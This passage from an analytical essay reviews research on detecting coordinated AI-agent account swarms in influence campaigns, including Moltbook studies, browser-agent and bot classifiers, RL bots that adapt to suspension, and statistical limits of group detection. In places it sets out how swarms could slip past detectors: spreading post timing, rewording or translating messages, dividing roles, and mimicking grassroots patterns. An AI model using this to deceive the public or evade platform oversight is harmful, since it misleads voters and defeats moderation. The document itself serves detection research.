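| The period in which anyone took that kind of action | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's usual hours | 54% |
| The times at which all accounts acted on the same item | 36% |

A baseline that accounts for more organic behaviour also masks more real coordination. The last baseline in the table is particularly weak on obscure items. If only two accounts in the data shared a link, the baseline consists entirely of their own actions, so nothing they did can look unusual.

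The simpler baselines were best at identifying the campaigns' members. With the second baseline in the table and reposts as the trace, one method had a median F1 score of 62 out of 100, compared with 39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. It had the advantage of being given the number of campaign accounts to find. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the data also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The known campaigns did little to imitate ordinary timing, perhaps because platforms mainly catch campaigns that don't.

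Almost every network contained a cluster denser than expected by chance, whether or not that cluster was the campaign. When the team combined all seven traces, the clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts, with a median precision between 4% and 22% depending on the baseline. An investigator who finds a dense cluster therefore has to show that the baseline allows for the similarity that fans, friends and news produce.

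In theory, combining several traces makes weaker coordination detectable. If M traces are independent and equally informative, the signal needed in each falls by a factor of √M, so four traces would halve it. The actual gain was smaller. On average, two accounts that overlapped at all did so in only 1.34 of the seven traces, and different members of a campaign often coordinated in different ways. Every campaign that was easy to detect with combined traces was already easy to detect with at least one trace alone.

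The size of the group matters much more. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score that averages zero among independent accounts if the baseline is correct. Their simplest test adds up the scores of all pairs. It can detect a group of k accounts among n if the average score within the group is above

√(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The required average is 0.014 for the candidate's thousand accounts among 10,000. For a group of forty, even the best fast test in the paper requires an average of about 2.6, roughly 180 times as much.

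A signal as faint as 0.014 is useful only if the baseline is almost perfect. When the baseline allowed for each account's usual hours, the average score of ordinary pairs was typically 0.005 instead of zero. Across 50 million pairs, that error would add up to about 35 times the combined signal of a thousand coordinated accounts at the threshold.

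## How human-like AI agent accounts are, and how account-level detectors fare

If forty coordinated accounts are too few for a group-level detector, a platform may have to recognise them one at a time. The difficulty depends on how human-like each account is in several respects, and an account can be human-like in some but not others. An agent may write like a resident of the town but post faster than anyone can type, or keep ordinary hours but never answer replies.

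Much of the recent evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum only for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, software that periodically wakes an agent to read the forum and decide whether to post. They post openly as AI, so Moltbook shows how agents behave when they have no reason to pass for people. The data also contain an unknown amount of human activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a security flaw that let people post as any agent, and cites a finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed.

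### Wording and persona

For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built AI agents from the posting histories of real Telegram channels and gave each agent its channel's language, topics and activity pattern. The agents wrote recognisably machine-like text, and their posts were about 40 times more similar in meaning than those of the real channels.

A reader who sees only one account cannot notice this uniformity. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to tell simulated bots from real Reddit users by their text. It classified 39% of accounts correctly without examples and 71% after seeing five. Human judges also found the task difficult. The simulated Reddit bots therefore matched people fairly well as individual writers, unlike the Telegram agents.

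The Moltbook studies are too short to show whether agents can keep up a persona for months, as Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to do. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) covers 15 days, during which 13% of authors posted every day, and leaves to later work whether an account's style stays consistent. In Li's two weeks of data, three quarters of the agents that at first seemed to run by themselves later disappeared. Their owners may have lost interest, whereas a paid operator would have a reason to keep accounts going.

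### Posting times

Posting at fixed intervals often exposed older bots. Li looked for such regularity on Moltbook with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of one, one and ten hours also averages four hours between posts, but it scores about 1.1.

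Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as influenced by people, reasoning that an owner who tells an agent to post interrupts its schedule. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure and 55% were human-influenced. A 44-hour shutdown partially tested this classification, because every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Agents with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, a much larger share than usual, which suggests that their owners were paying closer attention.

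Irregular timing is still poor evidence that a person is involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but their median gaps were under four minutes. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. Li excluded comments because agents post them in reaction to others, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But an account that reacts to whatever appears on a forum will post irregularly even if no person prompts it.

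The expected schedule is also uncertain. Li puts OpenClaw's usual interval at four hours or more, while *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives a default of 30 minutes. A rule that looks for one interval could miss agents that follow the other.

Agents can also be more active at certain hours of the day. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, probably because owners ran their agents while at their own computers. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) tested the 20 most active agents and found that none spread its activity evenly over the day. Several did most of their posting within two to six hours. A platform that looks for accounts that post around the clock would therefore miss many agents, even ones that are not trying to hide.

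Speed separates agents from people more clearly. The median Moltbook post received its first comment after 16 seconds, and 90% received one within a minute. But the forum has thousands of agents, so these figures measure how quickly the fastest one responds and are weak evidence of a typical agent's speed. The mayoral candidate's accounts, which post a few comments each over a campaign, would not need to respond that quickly.

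### Replies and network position

Moltbook's agents differ from people most visibly in how they converse. When one agent comments on another's post, the second rarely interacts with the first in return. Li found that this reciprocity was 23 times lower among autonomous agents than in human social networks. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Two agents usually first interacted because one found the other's new post in its feed, and seldom because of a mention or a message.

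A few accounts may skew some of these averages. Four accounts run as a bot farm wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Moltbook's agents also had no common task that required them to persuade anyone. An agent instructed to persuade residents might answer more of the people who reply to it, so low reciprocity may be specific to Moltbook's agents rather than a limit on what agents can do.

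The network as a whole looks more like a human one. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days and finds that a few agents were extremely active while most did little, as on human platforms. Agents were on average 2.9 steps apart. But many kinds of network have this shape, so it is weak evidence that agents choose their contacts as people do. The overall shape also doesn't show an individual account's position, which depends partly on whether genuine users choose to reply to it.

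### Operating a browser

A platform can also examine how an account's operator uses the website. A browsing agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by clicking and typing in a web browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven such agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, with 56 students. The agents and students used a specially built website to book a flight, shop and take part in a forum. On the forum, they had to open a thread, read it and write a long reply, which is close to what a fake account does.

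The team recorded the agents' browser fingerprints, which combine details such as screen size and time zone, and their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The fingerprints were of limited use because several agents shared the same one. The agents' behavior was much more distinctive. Some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing them, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the screen.

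FP-Agent, the classifier trained on these features, detected all seven agents. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, detected one. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it had trained on about 80% of the visits by the same seven agents and students. The team warns that future agents may behave more like people.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four classifiers to separate people from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 recorded sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three classifiers each mistook 30% to 39% of the sessions for human activity. The fourth caught every session, but the team considers it fragile because it relied on coincidental features, such as missing scroll events. When the team added agents to the training data as a separate category, every retrained classifier caught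 every agent.

The retrained classifiers kept doing so even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. They mainly recognised Playwright, the software that carried out Claude's clicks, because it does not produce the same stream of small signals as a physical mouse. The agent's pauses while the model decides what to do were a less important clue than the team had expected. Recognising Playwright is evidence that a program is operating the browser, but not that an LLM is choosing the actions.

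The choice of data may also partly explain the perfect score. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while Claude was filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and scrolling through pages. The classifier could have repeated the "earthquake" mistake by learning to tell these tasks apart.

Two other studies report similar success. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) classified agents, web crawlers and people with 100% accuracy on a test site, but only by combining several kinds of evidence, from request timing to behaviour on the page. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) also separated the three groups accurately, but describes agents as substantially harder to detect than older bots because agents use complete browsers, interact realistically and may run on the user's own device.

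These studies cover known agents on websites built or chosen for the test. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), published in October, says it is still unclear whether agents in general leave different patterns from people and older bots, partly because agents can reach a website in nearly all the same ways. Someone who runs the mayoral candidate's accounts through a browsing agent might leave useful evidence for the platform, but a program that sends posts directly, without a browser, would leave no mouse movements. Companies also sell browsing agents to ordinary customers, so a resident might use one to post a sincere complaint about parking.

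### BotSim: AI-driven bots among Reddit users

To test complete accounts, Qiao and colleagues collected a year of activity by 1,907 real users of six Reddit news forums and added 1,000 simulated bots. GPT-4o-mini wrote the bots' posts and selected which posts they answered. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics while also discussing other news. The team gave the bots personas and a memory of their earlier posts, and matched their activity to statistics for real users.

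They then tried 11 existing types of detector on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on five older datasets. The results for four detectors show the general pattern:

| Detector | Accuracy on Cresci-15 | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using account statistics | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| Neural network using text | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| RoBERTa, using text and account statistics | 95% | 85% | 68% |
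| BotRGCN, which also uses links between accounts | 99% | 87% | 90% |

Labeling every account in BotSim-24 as human would be right about 66% of the time. RoBERTa, a language model that had done well on the older datasets, was barely better, and the text-only detector was worse.

Qiao and colleagues retrained each detector on part of BotSim-24 before testing it on the rest, so the drop shows that these bots were hard to recognise even for detectors trained on hundreds of them. Detectors trained only on older datasets might have done worse still, but the experiment did not test this, contrary to Antonakaki and Ioannidis's description of BotSim.

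BotRGCN's result is less impressive than it looks because the team added the bots after the real users' activity had taken place, so no real user could reply to a bot. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that examines links could use the missing replies to separate the two groups. To estimate the effect, they reversed some links so that people appeared to reply to bots. Detection got worse at first, then improved as they reversed more links, probably because the reversed links formed a new pattern.

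The simulation is also a limited test of evasion. The team designed the bots' disguise around published detection methods, but the bots had no information about which detectors they would face and could not change their behaviour after being caught.

### TRACE-Bot and the value of a profile

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same simulated bots. Its detector combines three kinds of data about an account. It uses profile items such as the name, description and number of followers. It also takes the order of the account's posts, reposts and replies and measures how far this sequence can be compressed, since repetitive behaviour compresses well. Finally, it uses scores that estimate how likely an LLM is to have written the posts.

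TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on the real fox8 botnet and 97.5% on BotSim-24. The best rival detector was less than a percentage point behind on each. Others did far worse, and one that used only the sequence of an account's actions scored 82% on fox8 but only 53% on BotSim-24.

Wang, Lin and colleagues credit the combination of text and behaviour for TRACE-Bot's success, but their own figures suggest that the profile did most of the work:

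| Data given to TRACE-Bot | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores for posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

TRACE-Bot performed as well using only profile data as the full version did on fox8, and slightly better on BotSim-24. Using only behaviour data, it performed close to chance on BotSim-24, where half of the test accounts seem to have been bots.

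TRACE-Bot may have picked up on profile differences that came from how each dataset was made. An LLM generated the usernames and descriptions of the simulated bots, and TRACE-Bot uses this text, unlike the detectors in the BotSim test that relied on account statistics. In the fox8 data, the genuine accounts came from collections several years older than the botnet, so some profile differences may only reflect that age gap. Neither explanation is certain, but either would make the results a poor guide to how TRACE-Bot would perform on a real platform.

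Wang, Lin and colleagues trained and tested TRACE-Bot separately on each dataset, so the test bots always came from a family included in its training data. They did not train it on one botnet and test it on the other, the kind of test Echeverría and colleagues had run with older bots. Both sets of bots had stopped changing before the test began.

### Short posts and AI-assisted writers

Detectors of AI-written text usually measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, but a short comment gives them little text to work with. TRACE-Bot tries to overcome this by summarising the scores of all of an account's posts, for example by taking their average and maximum. Using these scores alone, it caught 90% of the fox8 bots but also flagged about a quarter of the genuine accounts. The earlier classifiers tested in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* could not tell the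 same botnet from ordinary Twitter users.

Much less is known about detection in languages other than English. Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider text detectors unreliable on short social media posts in several languages. TRACE-Bot's evaluation covered only English, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* notes a lack of work on datasets in other languages. A platform that applied an English detector's threshold to Turkish or Hindi comments would have little basis for predicting how many genuine residents it would flag.

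The genuine posts in the fox8 data predate ChatGPT, so a detector trained on them learns to separate AI-written text from the writing of people who had no AI assistant. Better detection of AI-written text would only make it more likely to flag real people who use an assistant, such as a woman who asks one to draft her comments on local politics.

The opposite mistake is possible too. People can write for fake accounts, so knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a post does not settle whether the account is fake. Paid staff wrote for many earlier influence campaigns, and on Moltbook some people apparently posed as AI agents. A research group that examined about 47,000 early Moltbook posts called their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

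### People and detectors against bots that adapt

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an experiment with bots that could respond to the detectors used against them, unlike the bots in BotSim and fox8. Developers had trained these bots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The bots gained rewards for attracting followers and changing opinions, and lost rewards when a detector suspended their accounts.

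The experiment ran for five days on DartPost, a social platform built for research. Four campaigns of 20 bots each promoted positions such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. Each campaign began with five active bots and could activate more when the detector suspended some. The bots decided when to post, what attitude to express and whom to follow. The study does not describe the bots as LLM agents, so it is better evidence about adaptation than about AI-written text.

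Of the 225 people who signed up, 86 actively took part. Each day they reported accounts they thought were bots, and nobody told them whether they were right. La Gatta and colleagues combined the reports, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate. They compared this panel with existing detectors trained on older bots, then with detectors retrained on the experiment's own accounts:

| Who or what made the decision | Precision | Detection rate | F1 score |
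|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of people | 67% | 51% | 58 |
| BotBuster, trained on older bots | 56% | 60% | 58 |
| RFS, trained on older bots | 49% | 65% | 56 |
| RFS, retrained | 74% | 71% | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, retrained | 71% | 79% | 75 |
| Retrained detectors combined | 83% | 68% | 75 |
| Retrained detectors and people combined | 87% | 68% | 76 |

The older detectors did little better than chance. One version of RFS, trained on a different collection, reached a higher F1 score of 68, but only by flagging every account. The bots faced this type of detector during the experiment, which gave them a particular incentive to learn to evade it.

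Retraining improved the detectors considerably, but it took place after the experiment had ended, when the bots could no longer adapt. The retrained detectors' scores therefore measure how well they recognised behaviour the bots had already shown. Some of the improvement might have disappeared if the bots had kept learning from suspensions.

People contributed less than the study's conclusion suggests. The percentages in the table fit a test with 80 bots and the 86 active participants. On those numbers, the combined detectors found 54 bots and wrongly flagged 11 people. With the panel's reports added, they still found 54 bots but wrongly flagged 8 people, three fewer than before.

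La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1 score of 80 for another way of combining people and detectors, which takes votes within many subgroups. They also report a precision of 74% and a detection rate of 75% for this method. If those two figures are correct, the F1 score should be about 74, not 80, because it can never exceed their average.

Participants looked at only some of the accounts, which was the panel's main weakness, and they never reported 38 of the 80 bots. Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. About 47% of accounts with one report were bots, compared with 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four. To give accurate reporters more weight, a platform would first have to check many of their past reports.

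People and detectors also tended to flag different accounts, so combining them could help. The daily reports did not become more accurate after the second day, perhaps because participants never learned which of their suspicions were correct. Using the panel's reports as training data raised one detector's F1 score by as much as 20% on one day but lowered it on others.

### What the successful detectors had learned

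Nearly all the high scores came from detectors that already knew the kind of bot or agent they were looking for:

| Test | Were the bots real? | Had the detector seen that kind before? | Could the bots react to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotSim | Simulated, among real users | Yes | No |
| TRACE-Bot | One real botnet and one simulated | Yes | No |
| Browser tests with agents in the training data | Real agents doing set tasks | Yes | No, though one team tried prepared imitations |
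| DartPost, detectors trained on older bots | Live bots built for the experiment | No | Yes, to RFS |
| DartPost, retrained detectors | Recordings of the same bots | Yes | No |

The detectors in this table are all signature detectors if classified by what their builders fitted them to. Even Li's timing rule, which requires no labelled accounts, relies on a trait of known software, because it identifies autonomous agents by whether they follow OpenClaw's schedule.

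The people on DartPost came closer to anomaly detection, because they had no examples of these bots and relied on their own sense of how people behave, perhaps along with ideas about what bots look like. Participants with a master's degree or higher had an F1 score of 7, compared with 54 for the others. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that the more educated participants may have done worse because they were looking for stereotypical signs of bots, such as repetitive posts and poor grammar. Only 14 participants were in the less educated group, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

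A signature learned from AI-driven bots may become outdated, as Botometer's did. The fox8 botnet posted in 2022 and 2023, and BotSim-24 used a model from 2024, so either would train a detector on text that newer models may no longer produce. The trace that exposed Claude's browser sessions depends on specific automation software and could disappear when that software changes.

Detectors can learn new signatures quickly, as they often did for older botnets. With 10% of its labelled training data, TRACE-Bot reached an F1 score of 90 on fox8, and with 40% it did about as well as with all of it.

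## Must a swarm's coordination show?

Group-level detectors might not need retraining for each new kind of bot, because a thousand accounts that each pass for human still work for the same client. The case for group-level detection rests on four premises:

1. The accounts in a swarm serve a shared aim.
2. Serving that aim makes their actions statistically dependent, so that what one account does helps to predict what another will do.
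3. This dependence differs from organic coordination among real people.
4. The observer has enough data to find the group and measure the difference.

If all four premises hold, a platform can detect the swarm no matter how human each account looks. The accounts in a swarm share an aim by definition, so only the other three premises are open to doubt.

### How small differences add up

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for pessimism, similar to the limit that Helman and Liepins proved for intrusion detectors. It proves a ceiling on the AUC of any detector of AI-written text:

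AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human-written text is in the set and the probability that a model-written text is. It is 0 if people and the model write in the same way, and 1 if they never produce the same text. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. In the paper's experiments, the distance shrank as language models became more advanced.

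Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector seldom has to judge a single text, since a Twitter account, for example, usually has many posts. Unless the human and AI sources are identical, the distance between collections of their texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. According to their theorem, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single texts, much as in Luo's formula for intruders. Their experiments used models no newer than Llama 2, but the theorem applies to any model.

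The same reasoning works for actions other than writing. Suppose a detector scores each action, and fake accounts score 0.1 standard deviations higher than genuine ones on average. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, adding up n of them gives

AUC = Φ(0.1 × √(n/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Actions | Best possible AUC | Ceiling from the theorem |
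|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A difference that is useless for judging one action is therefore almost conclusive after a thousand, if the actions are independent. The actions of one account rarely are, since someone who complains about parking on Monday may do so again on Tuesday. If the scores of any two actions had a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand actions would carry as much information as about 20 independent ones, and the AUC would be 0.62. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive results for dependent texts, but detection improves more easily with independent ones.

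### Finding the right accounts to pool

If each comment shows the same small difference and the comments are independent, a detector that examined the six comments from one of the mayoral candidate's accounts would have an AUC of 0.57. Pooling the 240 comments from the forty accounts that discuss the housing scheme would raise the AUC to 0.86. With the comments from all thousand accounts, the detector would hardly ever be wrong.

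This works only if the detector pools the right accounts. If it averaged the forty fakes with 360 residents, the AUC would fall to 0.64, even with ten times as many comments. There are about 10¹¹² ways to choose 40 accounts from 10,000, and some of those groups will look coordinated by chance.

Iannucci and colleagues calculate how strong the coordination must be to stand out from all these possibilities. For a group of forty among 10,000, a fast test needs an average timing score of about 2.6 per pair. Their formulas also give rough limits for slower tests:

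- If the group's average score is below 0.53, no test can reliably tell that the group exists.
- Above 0.75, a search through every possible group would reveal it, but no computer could finish the search.

An average of 0.53 is a faint signal. Under the paper's statistical model, independent accounts would act at least as closely together as the median pair in such a group about 35% of the time. At 2.6, the figure is 8%. Between 0.75 and 2.6, the data contain enough evidence of the group, but no known method can extract it in a reasonable time. This gap disappears when the group includes all thousand accounts, because a fast test can then detect a signal about as weak as any test could. Identifying a group's members is at least as hard as detecting that the group exists.

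Technical indicators can make the search unnecessary. If the platform already suspected the forty accounts because they shared devices, it would only have to test that one group. The required average would fall from 2.6 to about 0.04, so evidence too weak to find the group could still confirm the suspicion.

More data cannot correct a mistake in the baseline. Suppose the platform flags any group whose average score is more than 0.05 standard deviations above the baseline. If the baseline is right, going from 100 actions to 1,000 cuts the share of genuine groups it flags from 31% to 6%. But people in a town with a parking dispute may really score 0.1 standard deviations above the platform's average user. The extra data would then make the platform more confident in a false conclusion, raising the share of such groups it flags from 69% to 94%.

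### Why paid workers left traces

Campaigns run by people do seem to make accounts dependent. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), Keller, Schoch and colleagues explained this with principal-agent theory, which deals with people who hire others to act for them. Here the principal is the organiser, who wants posts that seem to come from many independent citizens, and the agents are the workers paid to write them. The workers care less about the campaign than the organiser does, and only they know how hard they work. Unless the organiser pays for close supervision, they save effort by copying text, creating similar accounts or posting from several accounts at once.

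Schoch and colleagues found other signs of paid work in the campaigns that Twitter disclosed. The accounts posted mostly during office hours, while ordinary users were more active in the evening. They were quieter at weekends, or on Fridays in campaigns linked to Muslim-majority countries. Groups of accounts also became active or fell silent together, as they would if the workers received instructions at the same time. Members of a grassroots movement take their cues from one another, so the team expected the movement's messages to spread more gradually and vary more.

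Some of these causes disappear when language models replace the workers. A model doesn't copy another worker's text to finish early, and it can post at any hour. The organiser can also supervise closely with little effort by having another model check every post. Other causes remain, because someone still decides what the campaign should say and when to change it, and the accounts may still share software and machines.

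Models are also a new source of similarity, as the uniform posts of the Telegram agents built by Antonakaki and Ioannidis showed. An operator therefore has to work to get variety, and has much the same reason to cut corners as the paid workers had. This suggests that cheap swarms will leave traces for some time, but that well-funded ones are less certain to.

### Agents that share only a goal

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents coordinate when nobody tells them how. The study simulated a social network of 50 agents, all run by the model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

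The team compared three conditions. In the first, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a plan. The team ran each condition three times, with 50 rounds per run.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
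|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts that two agents reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of campaign agents' reshares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

A shared goal alone produced most of the similarity. Even agents that did not know their teammates mostly reshared one another's posts. If they had chosen accounts at random, only about 18% of their reshares would have gone to the group. An operator therefore cannot make accounts behave independently just by keeping them from communicating.

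The experiment supports the premise that a shared aim creates dependence, but it probably overstates the effect. All ten agents had to promote the same hashtag, and nothing in the simulation removed accounts that looked coordinated. The ordinary agents included both supporters and opponents of the campaign, so they had more to disagree about. A comparison with only the 20 sympathetic agents would have better shown how a swarm differs from real supporters. Orlando and colleagues also note that they used a single model and a small network. They did not test a detector, so the study gives no false positive rate.

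### Campaigns that share a message but not their timing

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors on campaigns they had hidden among 195 real Telegram channels. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels that imitated the style of real ones. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's message. The messages were fictional, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys, or a vague rumour that a humanitarian corridor would open.

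The team created 20 kinds of campaign and generated each three times. In some, every channel posted the same text. In others, a language model reworded the message for each channel, translated it into Russian for half of them, or adapted it to each channel's voice. The channels posted either within five minutes of one another or over six hours. Each detector then ranked all the channels by how closely they resembled others:

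| What the detector compared | Easier campaigns | AUC | Harder campaigns | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Reworded posts that name an invented group | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day, with a vague rumour | 0.87–0.94 |

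A fifth detector, which looked for shared links, was perfect when the campaign used them and useless otherwise. The detector that compared meaning was much more robust. It used a language model that represents English and Russian posts in the same way, so it could match a post with its translation. In campaigns with four campaign posts a day, the shared aim showed clearly enough for this detector to find every one, including those that varied both their wording and their timing.

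The quieter campaigns were much harder to find, even though their AUC still looks high. Each had ten channels. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one of the campaign's channels on average when the campaign reworded its message, and usually none when it adapted the message to each channel's voice.

The detector's formula helps explain this. For each pair of channels, it divides the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of their total posts, then adds each channel's five highest results. Suppose every campaign post has a counterpart on the other channel. A channel with four campaign posts and ten cover posts a day then matches on 4 of its 14 posts and scores 5 × 4/14, or about 1.4. With one campaign post a day, it scores 5 × 1/11, or about 0.45. In a week of real data, a tenth of the ordinary channels scored above 0.44 because they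 covered the same news or relied on the same sources. A quiet campaign channel therefore resembles its partners about as much as those ordinary channels resemble one another.

A lower threshold would catch more of the quiet campaign, but it would flag some communities much more than others. To catch 80% of the campaign that used each channel's own voice, the detector had to flag 17% of the ordinary channels. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A detector that compared shared words had a different bias and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel.

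The results may overstate how well the detector that compared meaning works, because one model wrote all the cover posts, mostly in response to the same Russian state outlets. But the quiet campaigns used the same kind of cover posts, so the detector probably caught the louder campaigns because of their campaign posts. The invented channels also had only two weeks of history and did not react to detection, whereas real operations may use older accounts and change their behaviour when they lose some.

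### Divided roles

Detectors that look for similarity may miss a swarm whose accounts do different things. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) warns that a campaign can appear dispersed when an observer looks at single accounts, yet still be coordinated as a system. One of the candidate's accounts might raise the parking problem, another might reply with a story about the old market, and a third might only like both comments, so the three would have few actions in common.

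If the second account regularly replies to the first, their posts are still dependent, because the first account's posts help to predict the second's. Olejnik and colleagues therefore list role division among the signals that could expose a campaign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) also proposes looking for divided tasks, as well as for accounts that simultaneously change how they frame an issue. A detector would have to distinguish these signals from ordinary group life, since some members of a residents' association also write while others applaud.

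The detector also has to make more comparisons. With seven kinds of action, it makes seven comparisons per pair of accounts if it only compares actions of the same kind, but 49 if any kind might be linked to any other. More comparisons produce more coincidences, so each link has to be stronger to count as evidence. The limits that Iannucci and colleagues calculated also assume that every pair in the group is equally coordinated, which would not be true of a swarm with specialised teams.

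Campaigns that divide roles among accounts have often still left simple links between them. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran some accounts that posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others that posed as Trump supporters. The detector by Schoch and colleagues linked both groups in one large network. They had posted about some of the same topics, such as #OscarsSoWhite, a hashtag about the lack of Black Oscar nominees. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, some AI agents proposed that each teammate highlight a different aspect of the message, but several wanted everyone to use the same key phrases.

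### Swarms that behave like a movement

A swarm is hardest to detect when its accounts' actions depend on one another in the same way as those of people in a real movement. A detector then has to distinguish the swarm from a group of real supporters rather than from independent users. The statistical distance between the swarm and the supporters could be close to zero even though both groups are obviously coordinated. If it were exactly zero, a million actions would be no more useful than one for telling them apart.

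Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring for improbable coordination, but they concede much of this. They expect attackers to train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots mobilisation, and they describe detection as an arms race that can raise an attacker's costs but cannot prevent every attack. This claim is much weaker than the four-premise argument's conclusion that a platform can detect any swarm.

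*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) goes further, calling manipulation by coordinated agents "fundamentally difficult to detect" because the agents are indistinguishable from people, persistent, responsive to context and easy to reconfigure. But persistence also helps the detector, since an account active for a year leaves a longer record than one active for a week. To imitate a real movement perfectly, an operator would also need to know at least as much as the platform does about how real movements behave. Operators can see public posts, but they usually cannot see how real activists' devices and logins are distributed.

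A swarm can become harder to separate from real people when it succeeds in persuading them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaign channels inside their simulation, where other AI agents could read them. In each of two runs with a reworded message, 15 ordinary agents restated the campaign's story in their own posts within a day of seeing it, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. Similarly, residents persuaded by the candidate's accounts would start to resemble those accounts, although they had done nothing deceptive.

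These runs are weak evidence about how often this would happen on a real platform. The detector performed poorly throughout the simulation, with an AUC of about 0.6, because all the agents wrote so similarly that even ordinary ones looked coordinated. The campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. But the result suggests that comparing the meaning of posts will become less useful if many real people start writing with help from the same few models.

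### What the observer cannot see

Even if a swarm differs from every real movement, no one can detect the difference without data that show it. Olejnik and colleagues point out that platforms restrict access to their data and that campaigns can spread across several platforms. A researcher who receives a random 10% of all posts has only 1% of the matching pairs, because both posts in a pair have to be in the sample. A 1% sample contains only one pair in 10,000.

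Some data sets also leave out how accounts influenced one another. If one user retweets a post and a second user retweets it after seeing that retweet, Twitter's data show both as retweeting the original author. A chain of people passing on a message therefore looks the same as a group responding directly to one source. Di Marco and colleagues worked with chains reconstructed on the assumption that people retweet from the most recent retweeter they follow. This assumption is plausible for ordinary users but may be wrong for accounts that receive their instructions elsewhere.

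A platform has far better data, but it also has to wait until it has enough. Olejnik and colleagues note that important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded. The candidate's forty accounts will not have posted all 240 comments until the end of the race. The platform might still be able to remove the accounts then, but most voters would already have read the comments.

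## Base rates and the real people who get flagged

To stop a swarm before election day, a platform has to act on weaker evidence, so it will flag more genuine users. Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can flag mostly real people, because genuine accounts vastly outnumber those in any one swarm.

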